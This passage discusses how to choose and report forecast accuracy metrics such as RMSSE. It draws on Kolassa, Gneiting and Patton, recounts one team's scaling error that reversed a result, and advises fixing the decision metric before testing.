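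Moghadasi and Ghaderi draw the opposite conclusion from Kolassa's work. They argue that because rankings depend on the metric, a paper that reports only one has made a choice it usually does not defend, and they report four themselves. Islam and Mohammed report two because they treat agreement between the metrics as evidence and disagreement as a warning. They learned this from their own mistake. Their first analysis found that Field Nation's rule for choosing methods did worse than the production method. In calculating the rule's RMSSE, they had divided by the benchmark's MAE instead of its larger RMSE, which inflated the RMSSE and reversed the result.

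Kolassa's objection is right about metrics with different targets, and the solution is to make a separate forecast for each metric, as Gneiting did for the fourth forecaster in the simulation. The objection is weaker for metrics that share a target. If two such metrics disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one of Patton's conditions must have failed. For example, the models may use different information or fit different parts of the range well, and a single metric would not have revealed this.

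Neither argument justifies choosing the metric after seeing the results. In the ten-transaction example, each of the three models wins on at least one common metric, so someone who chooses the metric afterwards could argue for any of them. A company can avoid this by choosing one metric for the decision before the test and using the others only to understand the result.
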